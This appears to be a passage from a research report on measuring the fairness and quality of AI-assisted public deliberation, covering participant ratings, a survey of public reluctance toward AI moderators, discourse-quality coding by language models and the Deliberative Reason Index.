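Participants can also prefer a less equal process. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe choosing how Stanford's platform for video discussions would decide who speaks next. They considered a simple queue that everyone could see and a weighted queue that was harder to follow but divided speaking time slightly more equally. Early testing favoured the simple queue, and they adopted it. That may well have been the right choice, since participants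 can check a visible queue for themselves.

### Ratings from people who took part

Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that after sessions with the Habermas Machine, participants said they felt they had influenced the final outcome "a majority of the time" and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They also often said they had learned about the issue and liked the process.

Having influence is close to having a voice, and not being pressured is somewhat related to being respected. Learning from a process or liking it is different from finding it fair, because people can learn a lot from a biased process and enjoy it. The summary also gives no figures, so "a majority" could mean 55% or 90%, and it includes no comparison with groups that had a human mediator.

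Most participants overall could also report having influenced the outcome even if most dissenters felt they had not. Minority members made up 29% of a group on average. If 80% of the majority and only 20% of the minority felt they had influenced the outcome, the overall figure would be 63% (0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 20). The low level of pressure is easier to believe, because participants never met and nobody could argue with them or stare at them.

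Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, studied an AI-run Deliberative Poll about solar energy, held on the Stanford platform in 2020 with around 150 people in Japan. They compared its survey ratings with those from earlier in-person polls that had human moderators, one of which was also in Japan, on a similar topic and with a similar pool of participants.

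Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the platform performed "on par" with the in-person deliberation. Participants rated statements such as "opposing arguments were considered" and "I learned a lot about people very different from me." The first comes closest to fairness, although it doesn't cover whether anyone favoured one side. The researchers also report preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally on the platform. Equal participation is a measure of actual fairness, and it is useful alongside the ratings because people's impressions of inclusiveness can be wrong, as they were in the charity experiments.

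The Japanese comparison was not randomised, and it changed both the format, from in-person to online, and the moderation, from human to software. If meeting online lowered ratings by half a point and automated moderation raised them by half a point, the two groups' ratings would look equal. An experiment by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, suggests that the format matters a little. Participants enjoyed face-to-face deliberation about half a point more than online deliberation, with no detectable difference on other key measures. Nesta warns that its results may not apply to other platforms.

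A trial in Finland, described by Gelauff and colleagues (2026), had a better design. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. The second and third groups both met online but differed in who moderated and in the software they used. The main finding was that opinions shifted similarly in all three groups. Fairness ratings from a trial like this would be much better evidence than the Japanese comparison.

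How much a facilitator intervenes matters, as well as who or what the facilitator is. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, warns that excessive moderation may make a process seem less fair and legitimate, because people censor themselves or under-represented groups get shut out. The Stanford platform intervenes as little as possible and has no moderator character that speaks to the group. Its good ratings may be partly due to this, and might not carry over to a chatbot that keeps summarising what people have said.

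### The AI penalty

All these ratings come from people who had agreed to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults who had not agreed to take part in a deliberation. They recruited them in February 2025 from an online panel in Germany, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education.

Each person read short descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating. Chance decided which three tasks the description assigned to "AI tools" and which three to "human moderators". Apart from this, the wording was almost identical. After each description, people said how interested they would be in joining such a session, and how far they agreed with five statements about it. In substance, these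 were:

1. People like me would struggle to be heard (reverse-scored)
2. It would be easy to find the best policy
3. The discussion and the policymaking would be fair
4. I would trust the process
5. Many different views would have a place

The first statement is reverse-scored, so strong disagreement with it counts as a high score. The average of the five items is the expected quality of the deliberation. Four of the items are about voice, fairness, trust or openness to different views, but the second is about finding good solutions, so the index measures more than perceived fairness.

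| | Human moderators | AI tools | Average difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part (above the midpoint) | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 (95% interval −0.34 to −0.26) |
| Expect good quality (above the midpoint) | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 (95% interval −0.32 to −0.26) |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty. Dividing the differences by the standard deviations of all the answers gives rough effect sizes of 0.15 for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality. Both are small, but a fall from 47.4% to 40.0% means losing about one in six willing people.

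People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise contributions, highlight and organise arguments, or combine opinions. An AI mediator does roughly these tasks, which researchers tend to regard as the most promising uses of AI in deliberation. People rated AI about the same as humans for fact-checking.

The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, and smaller among those who saw more benefits and among those who thought AI could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. People who used AI more often were slightly less reluctant to take part, though they didn't expect better quality. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

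The study estimated the penalty on willingness at about 0.30 for someone with average attitudes, and each extra point on the AI risk scale increased it by 0.13. The penalty would therefore be about 0.56 for someone two points more worried and only 0.04 for someone two points less worried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that people with favourable attitudes to AI show no penalty.

They call this a new "deliberative divide" that cuts across familiar divisions such as education. Education did not predict overall willingness to take part. But the planned analyses of who reacts worse to AI covered attitudes and experience, not education, so they don't show whether the penalty differs between graduates and non-graduates.

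At the end, the researchers asked people why they were not interested. Among the 761 who had chosen one of the two lowest interest ratings at least once, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted these answers into categories.

The respondents read one or two sentences about each task that an AI system might do, but did not use one. Seeing AI and human versions side by side may also have encouraged a contrast that a real invitation would not. But most people who receive an invitation know just as little about the system. The survey covers one country in early 2025, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

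### Why participants approve and others stay away

The high ratings from participants and the low expectations of the public are compatible, because the people who would give low ratings may never take part. Suppose a council invites 1,000 people to an AI-run discussion:

| | Invited | Take part | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI | 400 | 200 | 6 |
| Wary of AI | 600 | 60 | 4 |

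The 260 participants give an average rating of 5.5. If all 1,000 people invited had taken part and rated the process like others in their row, the average would be 4.8. People who are wary of AI make up 60% of those invited but only 23% of participants. The council could correct the average by asking everyone about their attitude to AI in the invitation and giving the wary participants more weight. Even the corrected average might be too high, since the wary people who stayed away would probably have given lower ratings than those who came.

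Participants can all be treated well in a discussion that leaves out much of the public. That exclusion is a separate fairness problem, and no survey of participants would reveal it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that much of the research showing satisfaction with AI used people who were required or paid to take part, while real deliberations depend on volunteers.

Experience may also change people's minds. Someone who expects a cold, biased machine might find it reasonable after an hour. Researchers could check this by recording how fair each participant expects the process to be and how fair they rate it afterwards. If wary participants expected to give it a 3 and then gave it a 5, experience would explain part of the gap. The best way to test who stays away is to run both kinds of session, invite a random half of the public to each, and count who turns up.

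### Approval that rests on a belief in objectivity

Participants might also approve of an AI mediator for a mistaken reason. In May 2025, *Science* published a letter about the Habermas Machine by Joshua Cohen, the philosopher who ties legitimacy to free and reasoned agreement, and Henrik Kugelberg. MINT Lab, a philosophy of AI research group, summarizes their argument in *Letter in Science (2025)*. Cohen and Kugelberg think participants may trust the system because it seems objective, when that impression rests on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the model's tuning. They call for research into how such perceptions affect the outcome.

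A ranking method is not neutral. In the group of five, votes at 16 in all elections had the higher average rating and a local trial had the higher minimum rating. Both calculations are exact, but somebody had to decide which to use. Training involves similar choices. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that people over 65 were underrepresented in the machine's training sample, so it learned less about what they find acceptable. If Ewan thinks the computer simply worked out what the group believes, he has overlooked these choices.

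Cohen and Kugelberg's explanation requires people to know, or at least guess, that a machine produced the text. It is also hard to reconcile with the German survey, in which people expected AI to be worse than humans. But people who volunteer for AI experiments may be the ones who trust it most, so participants could trust AI too much even if the public trusts it too little. Participants may also be right that the machine is more impartial than an untrained human mediator, even if they think so because they misunderstand it.

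Tessler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In a later essay, which they first presented a month before the letter appeared, they discuss the opposite danger, that people will reject fair results because an algorithm produced them (Tessler et al., 2026). Their proposed remedy includes clear explanations of how the machine works, which might reassure people who think it is sinister and make those who think it is infallible more careful.

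An experiment could test the letter's claim directly. Researchers would show everyone the same statement and randomly vary two things: whether they say an AI or a human wrote it, and whether they explain how the author decided what to include. For the AI, the explanation would say that engineers chose the voting rule and the training data, and that other choices could have produced a different statement. Suppose readers then rate its fairness like this:

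| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "A human wrote this" | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| "An AI wrote this" | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The AI label raises approval by 0.5 points when people get no explanation but by only 0.1 when they get one, so most of the extra approval depended on people not knowing about the design. If the bottom-right figure were also 5.3, the extra approval would have remained after the explanation, and Cohen and Kugelberg's worry would look much weaker. The researchers should also ask people whether they think another team's system would have written the same statement, to check that the explanation changed what they believe.

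Such an experiment needs a large sample because it compares one difference with another. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a gap of 0.4 between the two differences with 80% probability takes about 440 people in each of the four cells, or 1,760 in total. The experiment also involves telling some participants something false about who wrote the text. Researchers could avoid this by using a statement that a human and an AI wrote together, and truthfully emphasising either the human's part or the AI's.

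### A biased process that everyone rates as fair

Suppose a council uses a simple AI mediator that predicts how people would vote on its drafts and shows them only the winner. The mediator writes two drafts, "Full" (voting at 16 in all elections) and "Trial" (local elections first). Ana and Ben prefer "Full", while Carla, Dev and Ewan prefer "Trial", so "Trial" should win 3 to 2. But Dev writes in non-standard English, and the mediator wrongly predicts that he prefers "Full", so "Full" wins 3 to 2.

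The five then rate the fairness of the process 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, an average of 5.6. They all had the same time to write, and the statement politely mentions each person's concern. Dev thinks he was simply outnumbered. He never saw "Trial", so he doesn't know that the system counted his vote for the wrong side. Breaking down the ratings by how people write might not reveal this kind of error, because people like Dev don't know they have a reason to complain.

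An audit would have to examine the system itself. Tessler and colleagues (2026) identify three steps that could introduce unfairness: writing the drafts, predicting how people would rank them, and combining the rankings. Dev's problem is in the second step. Auditors could detect it by asking participants to choose between random pairs of drafts, including losing ones, and comparing their choices with the predictions.

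Suppose the system predicts 160 of 200 choices correctly (80%) for people who write in standard English and 110 of 200 (55%) for people who don't. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, and 55% is barely better than tossing a coin. The auditors could then repeat each election with people's real rankings and count how often the winner changes. They could also rewrite opinions like Dev's in standard English, keeping the content the same, and run the system again. Any change in the winner would then be due to how the opinions were written.

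Accurate predictions would not help Ewan if every draft supported votes at 16. The Habermas Machine avoided exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make its drafts represent different views. Auditors should therefore compare the range of the drafts with the range of the original opinions. For the last stage, they can apply several voting rules to the same rankings and publish how often the winner differs. Participants can then see how much depended on the choice of rule, though a different winner doesn't prove that the council chose the wrong one.

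Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing participants the system's predictions during the deliberation so that participants can correct them. Dev would then have seen that the system predicted he would prefer "Full", and could have objected before it counted his vote.

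## Scoring the quality of the discussion

Fairness ratings depend on what participants noticed, so researchers also score transcripts of the discussion. The most established method is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues introduced in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) and tried out on a House of Commons debate. Researchers now use versions of it to judge whether AI improves conversations between members of the public.

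### What coders look for

In Habermas's discourse ethics, people test a norm by arguing about it under fair conditions. Anyone may speak, speakers justify what they assert and consider the common good, and everyone respects the others and their arguments. Steenbergen and colleagues translated these ideals into an index of behaviour that a coder can observe. Habermas also expects speakers to be sincere, but the index has no code for sincerity, which coders can't judge from a transcript.

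Coders score one speech at a time, meaning what one person says at one point in the debate. They look for a demand, which is a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen, and they leave out off-topic remarks and clarifying questions. Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, set out the codes with numerical values:

| Dimension | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision ends the speech. 1: the speaker can talk normally |
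| Level of justification | 0: no reason. 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand, or only an illustration. 2: one complete link. 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to the interest of a particular group. 1: neutral. 2: appeals to the common good, meaning either the greatest number or the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0: only negative remarks. 1: neutral. 2: at least one positive remark |
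| Respect for other people's demands | The same three levels |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them. 1: mentions but degrades them. 2: mentions them neutrally. 3: values at least one |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position. 1: suggests a compromise that belongs on another agenda. 2: suggests one on the question at hand |

Coders don't judge whether a reason is true or persuasive, so Ben can earn full marks for justification with his claim about voting habits, even though the corrected research doesn't support it.

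### Two messages scored

Suppose the group of five uses a text chat to discuss whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote. Nobody can interrupt in a chat, so Li and colleagues replaced the index's participation code with one for engagement, which is 1 if the writer responds to what someone else said and 0 otherwise. They scored each message by adding up its codes. The maximum score is 15 if either kind of common-good appeal counts as 2.

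Ben writes, "The voting age should be 16. It works in Austria." Carla writes, "Dev has a point about interest in politics. But the young will live longest with today's decisions, so they should have a say in them. Could we start with local elections?"

| Dimension | Ben | Carla | Reason for Carla's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 1 | She responds to Dev |
| Level of justification | 1 | 2 | "So" links her reason to her demand |
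| Content of justification | 1 | 2 | She appeals to fairness for people without a vote |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 | She neither praises nor criticises the young |
| Respect for demands | 1 | 1 | She doesn't comment on the proposal to keep the age at 18 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 | 3 | "Dev has a point" |
| Constructive politics | 0 | 2 | A local trial is a compromise on the same question |
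| **Total** | **4** | **12** | |

A bare "I'm against it" would score 3, because the neutral code is 1 on three of the dimensions. Carla's total is also uncertain, because another coder might read her remark about the young as an appeal to one group's interest, which would lower the content code from 2 to 0 and her total to 10.

The unit being scored matters even more. If Carla had sent her three sentences as separate messages, a strict coder would give them 7, 6 and 5, and her average would be 6 instead of 12 for the same words. Researchers who compare two versions of a chat tool should therefore check that neither encourages people to send shorter messages.

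Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have never established thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, and they propose using a best-practice case as a benchmark. The index is more useful for comparing discussions held under similar conditions than for judging whether any one of them was good.

### How researchers check agreement between coders

Steenbergen and colleagues reported how often two coders chose the same code, along with several statistics that a simple percentage can't replace. One of these, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

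κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In Li and colleagues' study, human raters and a language model agreed on whether a message was relevant to the policy in 93.5% of 108 cases. Most messages were relevant, so two coders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 75% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25, or about 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

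A correlation measures whether the coders give higher scores to the same messages. Two coders can agree on most codes and still have a low correlation. If both give nearly every message a 1 for respect towards groups, their codes will usually match, but they may completely disagree about which few messages deserve a 0 or a 2.

### From trained classifiers to language models

Hand coding is slow, so researchers began to train software on speeches that people had already coded. Behrendt and colleagues describe several such systems, including DelibAnalysis, which used the DQI, and their own AQuA, published in 2024. AQuA rates a comment on 20 dimensions, such as whether it gives a justification and whether it refers to other users, and combines the ratings into a single score. These classifiers need large sets of well-coded examples.

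A language model can apply a codebook from written instructions alone. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024), an early attempt, used a model's ratings to compare statements people made after a nudge from the platform with statements they made without one. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the codes, the conversation so far and one message to score. They had it score each message three times, then took the majority verdict on relevance and the rounded average of the codes.

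They then compared Gemma's scores with those of another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with human ratings. Three online raters scored each of 108 messages, and both the raters and Gemma classified 89 of the messages as relevant.

| Dimension | Correlation, Gemma and Gemini | Correlation, Gemma and humans | Same code, Gemma and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.59 | 0.57 | 87% |
| Level of justification | 0.82 | 0.74 | 61% |
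| Content of justification | 0.42 | 0.31 | 71% |
| Respect for groups | 0.32 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Respect for demands | 0.67 | 0.61 | 78% |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.77 | 0.49 | 43% |
| Constructive politics | 0.77 | 0.63 | 52% |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.70 | 15% |

The total ranks messages reasonably well, although Gemma's total was within one point of the human total for only 48% of them. Some of the single dimensions are much weaker. Gemma's scores for respect towards groups had a correlation of 0.05 with the human scores, so they are almost useless for predicting how humans would rank the same messages, despite the 73% match. Showing that an AI system made people more respectful towards a minority would therefore require human coders.

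### Codebooks written by a language model

Shizgal and colleagues suspected that part of the problem lies in the codebook, because codes designed for one setting may fit another poorly. For their Computational Discourse Quality Index (C-DQI), they had a language model write codebooks from academic literature on deliberation, from ten transcripts of Israeli parliamentary committee meetings, or from both. Six other models then scored 100 more transcripts with each codebook and with the original DQI.

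The researchers first put every category on a scale from 1 to 4:

rescaled score = 1 + 3 × (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

They average each category across all segments of a transcript, then average the categories. With engagement in place of participation, the formula gives Ben's chat message 1.79 and Carla's 3.43. Rescaling also changes how much some categories count. Responding to someone is worth one point out of 15 under simple addition, but after rescaling it is worth as much as going from ignoring a counterargument to praising it.

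Shizgal and colleagues measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of coders and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Alpha was 0.40 for the original DQI, 0.49 for the codebook based on literature, 0.46 for the mixed codebook, and 0.57 to 0.58 for the codebooks based on transcripts. Agreement on the original DQI's level of justification was only 0.08, barely better than chance.

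That is surprising, because Gemma's and Gemini's scores agreed most on level of justification in the chat experiment. The difference is probably due to the unit scored. Shizgal and colleagues scored segments of up to 1,500 words, with about 50 turns on average, but the codes describe a single speaker. When six speakers in a segment give reasons of varying quality, the instructions don't specify whose reasons to score.

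Higher agreement doesn't make the new codebooks better measures of deliberation. The models agreed most on categories such as procedural decorum (0.83 in one codebook), which covers behaviour like shouting and waiting one's turn. Such behaviour is easier to recognise than a complete argument. To test validity, the researchers had another model, GPT-6-luna, judge whether each exchange of three turns was good deliberation. All the codebooks had similar correlations with its judgments, ranging from 0.59 for the original DQI to 0.66.

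Those verdicts are uncertain. GPT-6-luna matched human judgments on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the humans had rated 36 of the 50 "poor", so a judge that always answered "poor" would have scored 72%. The test also left out exchanges the two human annotators disagreed on, which were presumably the hardest. The method is promising for studying one parliament over time. In an experiment on AI facilitation, researchers would have to fix the codebook before comparing conditions, since a codebook derived from the AI-assisted transcripts might favour their typical features.

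### The AI self-reflection experiment

Li and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with the DQI as its main outcome, and it is the clearest test so far of whether AI can improve how people talk to one another. Each of the 1,173 participants considered one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting the police use live facial recognition in public places, or requiring people on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer.

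Everyone first read a short factual briefing. Then 128 groups reflected with the chatbot, 132 reflected alone in writing, and 131 watched the irrelevant video. Afterward, each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI.

| Comparison | All 391 groups | 303 groups with opposing views | 88 groups without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reflection and video | *d* = 0.31 (*p* = .009) | 0.38 (*p* = .007) | 0.04 (*p* = .861) |
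| AI reflection and writing alone | 0.27 (*p* = .026) | 0.30 (*p* = .028) | 0.07 (*p* = .745) |
| Writing alone and video | 0.05 (*p* = .704) | 0.08 (*p* = .569) | −0.04 (*p* = .875) |

The *p*-values in the table are unadjusted. Correcting for the three main comparisons gives *p*-values, across all groups, of .026 for the AI against the video and .039 for the AI against writing alone. The advantage over the video remained significant when the researchers analysed the data in other ways. The advantage over writing alone was less secure, since it missed the usual .05 threshold when they gave each member of a group equal weight (*p* = .054) or analysed individuals instead of groups (*p* = .067).

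The AI groups scored 0.23 DQI points higher per message than the video groups. An average discussion had about 20 relevant messages, so this is roughly equivalent to five messages each scoring one level higher on one dimension. A reader comparing two transcripts might not notice a difference this small.

None of the seven dimensions differed significantly between the AI and video groups. The largest differences were in respect for counterarguments (0.08 points), level of justification (0.06) and constructive politics (0.05), which together make up about four-fifths of the total difference. Compared with writing alone, only level of justification was significantly higher (*p* = .035), and the researchers did not correct for testing seven dimensions. The experiment therefore provides better evidence of a small overall improvement than of which dimensions improved.

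Li and colleagues say the benefits were concentrated in groups whose members disagreed, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. The two subgroup estimates differ by 0.24 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. There were only 88 like-minded groups, and the estimate for them is compatible with the same 0.23-point effect. A difference would make sense, because nobody in a like-minded group has to answer an opponent. But most of the like-minded groups discussed public broadcasting, so the topic might explain the difference if there is one.

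Before the discussion, participants who had used the chatbot reported more empathy for people with the opposite view, and a better understanding of those people's reasons, than participants who had written alone (*d* = 0.15 and 0.17, respectively). After the discussion, the conditions were similar on most such measures. Those who wrote alone became slightly more extreme than the video watchers and felt they understood the policy less well. Li and colleagues suggest that writing exposed gaps in people's knowledge. Such a gap was admitted by 41.7% of the writers and 21.5% of the chatbot users, but admitting one did not predict better discussion.

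### How opinions moved in the experiment

During the reflection stage, the chatbot users' ratings moved more than other participants' ratings. In that stage, 13.8% of the chatbot users switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 7.4% of the writers and 6.4% of the video watchers.

Over the whole session, participants moved against facial recognition (by 0.34 points on the seven-point scale) and against the Medicaid requirement (by 0.33), and hardly moved on broadcasting. The direction of these shifts didn't depend on the condition. This is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't steering people, although it could have steered individuals in opposite directions without changing the average.

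The discussion brought group members closer together in all three conditions. The distance between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points in the chatbot groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.37 in the video groups. Li and colleagues interpret this as deeper consensus after AI reflection, but they don't report whether the differences between conditions were larger than chance would produce.

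In like-minded groups, members' average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion, while in mixed groups it stayed at about 1.9. A civil discussion in which people give reasons can therefore still make a like-minded group more extreme.

### When the judge is also the coach

Gemma 4 was both the reflection partner and the judge. People who had just spent seven minutes with it might have picked up its vocabulary or its way of balancing considerations, and a model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. If so, the AI groups would have scored higher without arguing any better.

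Gemini's scores partly address this concern. At the level of whole groups, they correlated at 0.88 with Gemma's, so the results don't depend on quirks unique to Gemma. But Google makes both models, and they may share preferences. The correlation also leaves plenty of room for bias, because about 23% of the variation in Gemma's group scores is not shared with Gemini's, while a *d* of 0.31 accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Recalculating the difference between conditions from Gemini's scores would be a more direct check, but Li and colleagues don't report that result alongside the agreement figures.

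The human ratings are more independent, and they show that the total score captures something people also recognise as quality. But there were only about 30 relevant messages per condition. If the gap between Gemma's score and the human score typically varies by about two points, an estimate of how much Gemma favoured one condition would have a margin of error of about one point. The effect under test was 0.23, so the sample is too small to detect a bias just large enough to account for the whole result.

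The checks make it unlikely that the scores are meaningless, but the scores could still be biased towards people coached by the same model. To test for this, human raters could score a few hundred messages from each condition without knowing which condition each came from, or researchers could use another company's model as the judge.

### An assistant that changed the tone

An earlier experiment measured quality by asking the participants. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In half of the conditions, one person in each pair received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, for rephrasing messages before sending them. The suggestions restated their partner's point, acknowledged the partner's right to hold it, or made the wording more polite. People could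 edit or ignore the suggestions, but accepted about two-thirds of them.

The partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they "felt heard and understood". They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case. Those who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation higher, perhaps because nobody was rephrasing the messages they received. The assistant produced no additional change in either person's position on guns, and the researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

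Argyle and colleagues set out to improve conversations without persuading anyone. They note that their measure differs from those that count interruptions or assess arguments and evidence. A conversation can feel better because people are kinder, even if both sides give the same reasons as before. A kinder conversation may still be worth having, but the ratings don't show that anyone judged gun policy more carefully.

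### Four hard cases for the index

**Polished but empty reasons can outscore a useful correction.** Suppose someone writes, "Votes at 16 would strengthen democracy, because democracy is stronger when more people can vote. They would also be fairer, since leaving people out is unfair." A coder could find two complete justifications and an appeal to the common good, for a total of 7. But both reasons would support votes at six just as well, so neither is a reason to choose 16 in particular. Someone else then replies to Ben, "The study behind your point about habit has been corrected, and the effect isn't there." This might change the group's decision, but it gets no score under the original rules because it contains no demand. Under the chat version it gets about 6.

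The code for counterarguments can penalize justified anger. Ana writes, "My sister pays tax, so she should have a say in how it's spent. Calling her too childish to vote is an insult." If she replaced the second sentence with "The worry about maturity is a fair one", her code would rise from 1 to 3. Her argument would be the same, but the group would no longer learn that someone had been insulting. The rules are also easy to satisfy superficially, because one positive remark outweighs any number of negative ones. Ana could keep the angry sentence, add that Dev has a point about interest in politics, and still get the full 3.

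**Storytelling.** Ewan describes caring for his mother at 16 and dealing with the council, which refused to speak to him because he wasn't an adult. His story may teach the others more about responsibility than an abstract argument would, but coders can give an illustration a justification score of only 1. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that deliberation should include such testimony, and the codebook that Shizgal and colleagues generated from academic literature has a category for it. A story can also mislead if the person in it is unusual. Coding stories separately from arguments would at least show how often people told them.

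**Text polished by AI.** A chatbot could turn Ben's four-point message into a courteous paragraph with two reasons and a compromise, even if he had considered none of them. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), language models deliberated with one another in 1,320 sessions. Their average AQuA score was 2.939, close to the 2.980 for humans in Europolis, a deliberative poll of European citizens. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the humans.

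If AI may have written a participant's messages, a high score is weak evidence of what that participant thinks. Researchers can keep each participant's original draft and score it separately from the edited message. They can also ask participants to explain their positions afterwards without assistance. Li and colleagues largely avoided the problem by keeping AI out of the group chat, although participants could still have used a chatbot in another window.

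### When participants never talk to each other

The DQI doesn't apply to the Habermas Machine because its participants never respond to one another. A coder could score the level and content of justification in their opinions. But giving everyone a zero for engagement and respect for counterarguments would make the process look disrespectful, when the format gives participants no opportunity to show respect.

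Participants' critiques are responses, so researchers could score whether they give reasons and propose a compromise. But this would be a different index, and its totals would not be comparable with those from a conversation. Scoring the group statement wouldn't measure the quality of the participants' discussion either, because the machine wrote it. If the statement carefully acknowledges Ewan's objection, that is evidence of how well the machine writes, but not of whether Ana, Ben and Carla ever considered the objection.

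## Whether reasons and positions fit together

A transcript can't show whether anyone took Ewan's objection into account, but surveys before and after the discussion can provide some evidence. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) compares how much people agree about the considerations with how much they agree about what to do. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) calculated the index for 19 deliberative forums and found that it usually rose.

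### The idea behind the index

After good deliberation, the more similarly two people weigh the considerations, the more similarly they should rank the options. If Ana and Carla both care most about fairness to the young, they should favour similar policies. If Ana and Ewan disagree about nearly every consideration, we should expect them to disagree about policy too. Niemeyer and colleagues call this match between reasons and positions intersubjective consistency, and a group can have a lot of it without agreeing on anything.

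They expect deliberation to produce it in two ways. People come to share an understanding of how the reasons bear on the options (coherence), and they take account of everything the group considers relevant, including points that don't suit them (integration). The group's agreement on what is relevant is a form of meta-consensus.

Intersubjective consistency concerns the whole group, unlike reflective equilibrium, which concerns whether one person's views fit together. Suppose Dev and Carla agree that few 16-year-olds follow politics. Dev thinks this is a reason to keep the voting age at 18, but Carla thinks it is a reason to lower the age, so that pupils cast their first vote while a teacher can still help them. Each person's views are coherent, but the group's score is lower because they draw opposite conclusions from the same consideration.

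### From ratings to a score

Niemeyer and Veri (2022), in *Deliberative Reason Index*, set out the calculation:

1. Each person sorts statements about the issue, often 20 to 40 of them, from "most disagree" to "most agree", and then ranks a smaller set of policy options.
2. For each pair of people, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the statements (ρ_cons) and another between their rankings of the options (ρ_pref). They use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order, −1 if their orders are exactly reversed, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.
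3. They plot each pair as a point, with agreement on considerations along the horizontal axis and agreement on options up the vertical axis. The pair's distance from the diagonal line where the two are equal is *d* = |ρ_pref − ρ_cons| ÷ √2.
4. For each person, they average the distances of all the pairs that include that person. If this average is *D*, the individual's DRI is (−2*D* + λ) ÷ λ, where λ is the largest average distance possible. It approaches √2 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, as the group grows.
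5. The group's DRI is the mean of the individual scores.

Suppose Ana and Ben's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their rankings of the options correlate at 0.2. Their distance from the line is 0.4 ÷ 1.41, or 0.28.

If λ is √2 ÷ 2, the square roots cancel out, which leaves the simpler version in *The Deliberative Deficit*:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

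If every pair in a group had Ana and Ben's gap of 0.4, the group would score 0.2. A score of 1 means that the two correlations match for every pair. An average gap of 0.5 gives a score of 0, which Niemeyer and Veri interpret as no consistency across the group, and an average gap of 1 gives −1.

A divided group can score well. Suppose Ana, Carla, Dev and Ewan rank five considerations and four options: votes at 16 in all elections, a local trial, keeping the age at 18 with a new youth council, and no change. Ana and Carla rank both ways of lowering the voting age above both ways of keeping it at 18, and Dev and Ewan do the opposite. Dev's and Ewan's rankings of each option differ by one position, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula gives a correlation between their rankings of 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (4 × 15), or 0.6.

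| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carla | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Ana and Dev | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana and Ewan | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Carla and Dev | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla and Ewan | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Dev and Ewan | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The average gap is 0.1, so the DRI is 0.8, even though the four are evenly split and their group agreement index is 0. Four people who ranked the options identically, but whose ratings of the considerations were unrelated, would have an agreement index of 100. But every gap would be 1, so their DRI would be −1.

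### Nineteen forums

The index originated in a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage rainforest. Beforehand, the jurors largely agreed that the rainforest and the nearby reef mattered, but they disagreed about whether to upgrade the road or close it, which Niemeyer and Veri blame on misleading claims from partisan campaigns. Deliberation changed few of the jurors' views on the considerations, mainly those affected by misinformation. Their preferences changed much more, and a strong majority ended up wanting to close the road. The DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49 (Niemeyer and Veri's earlier chapter gives the starting figure as −0.02).

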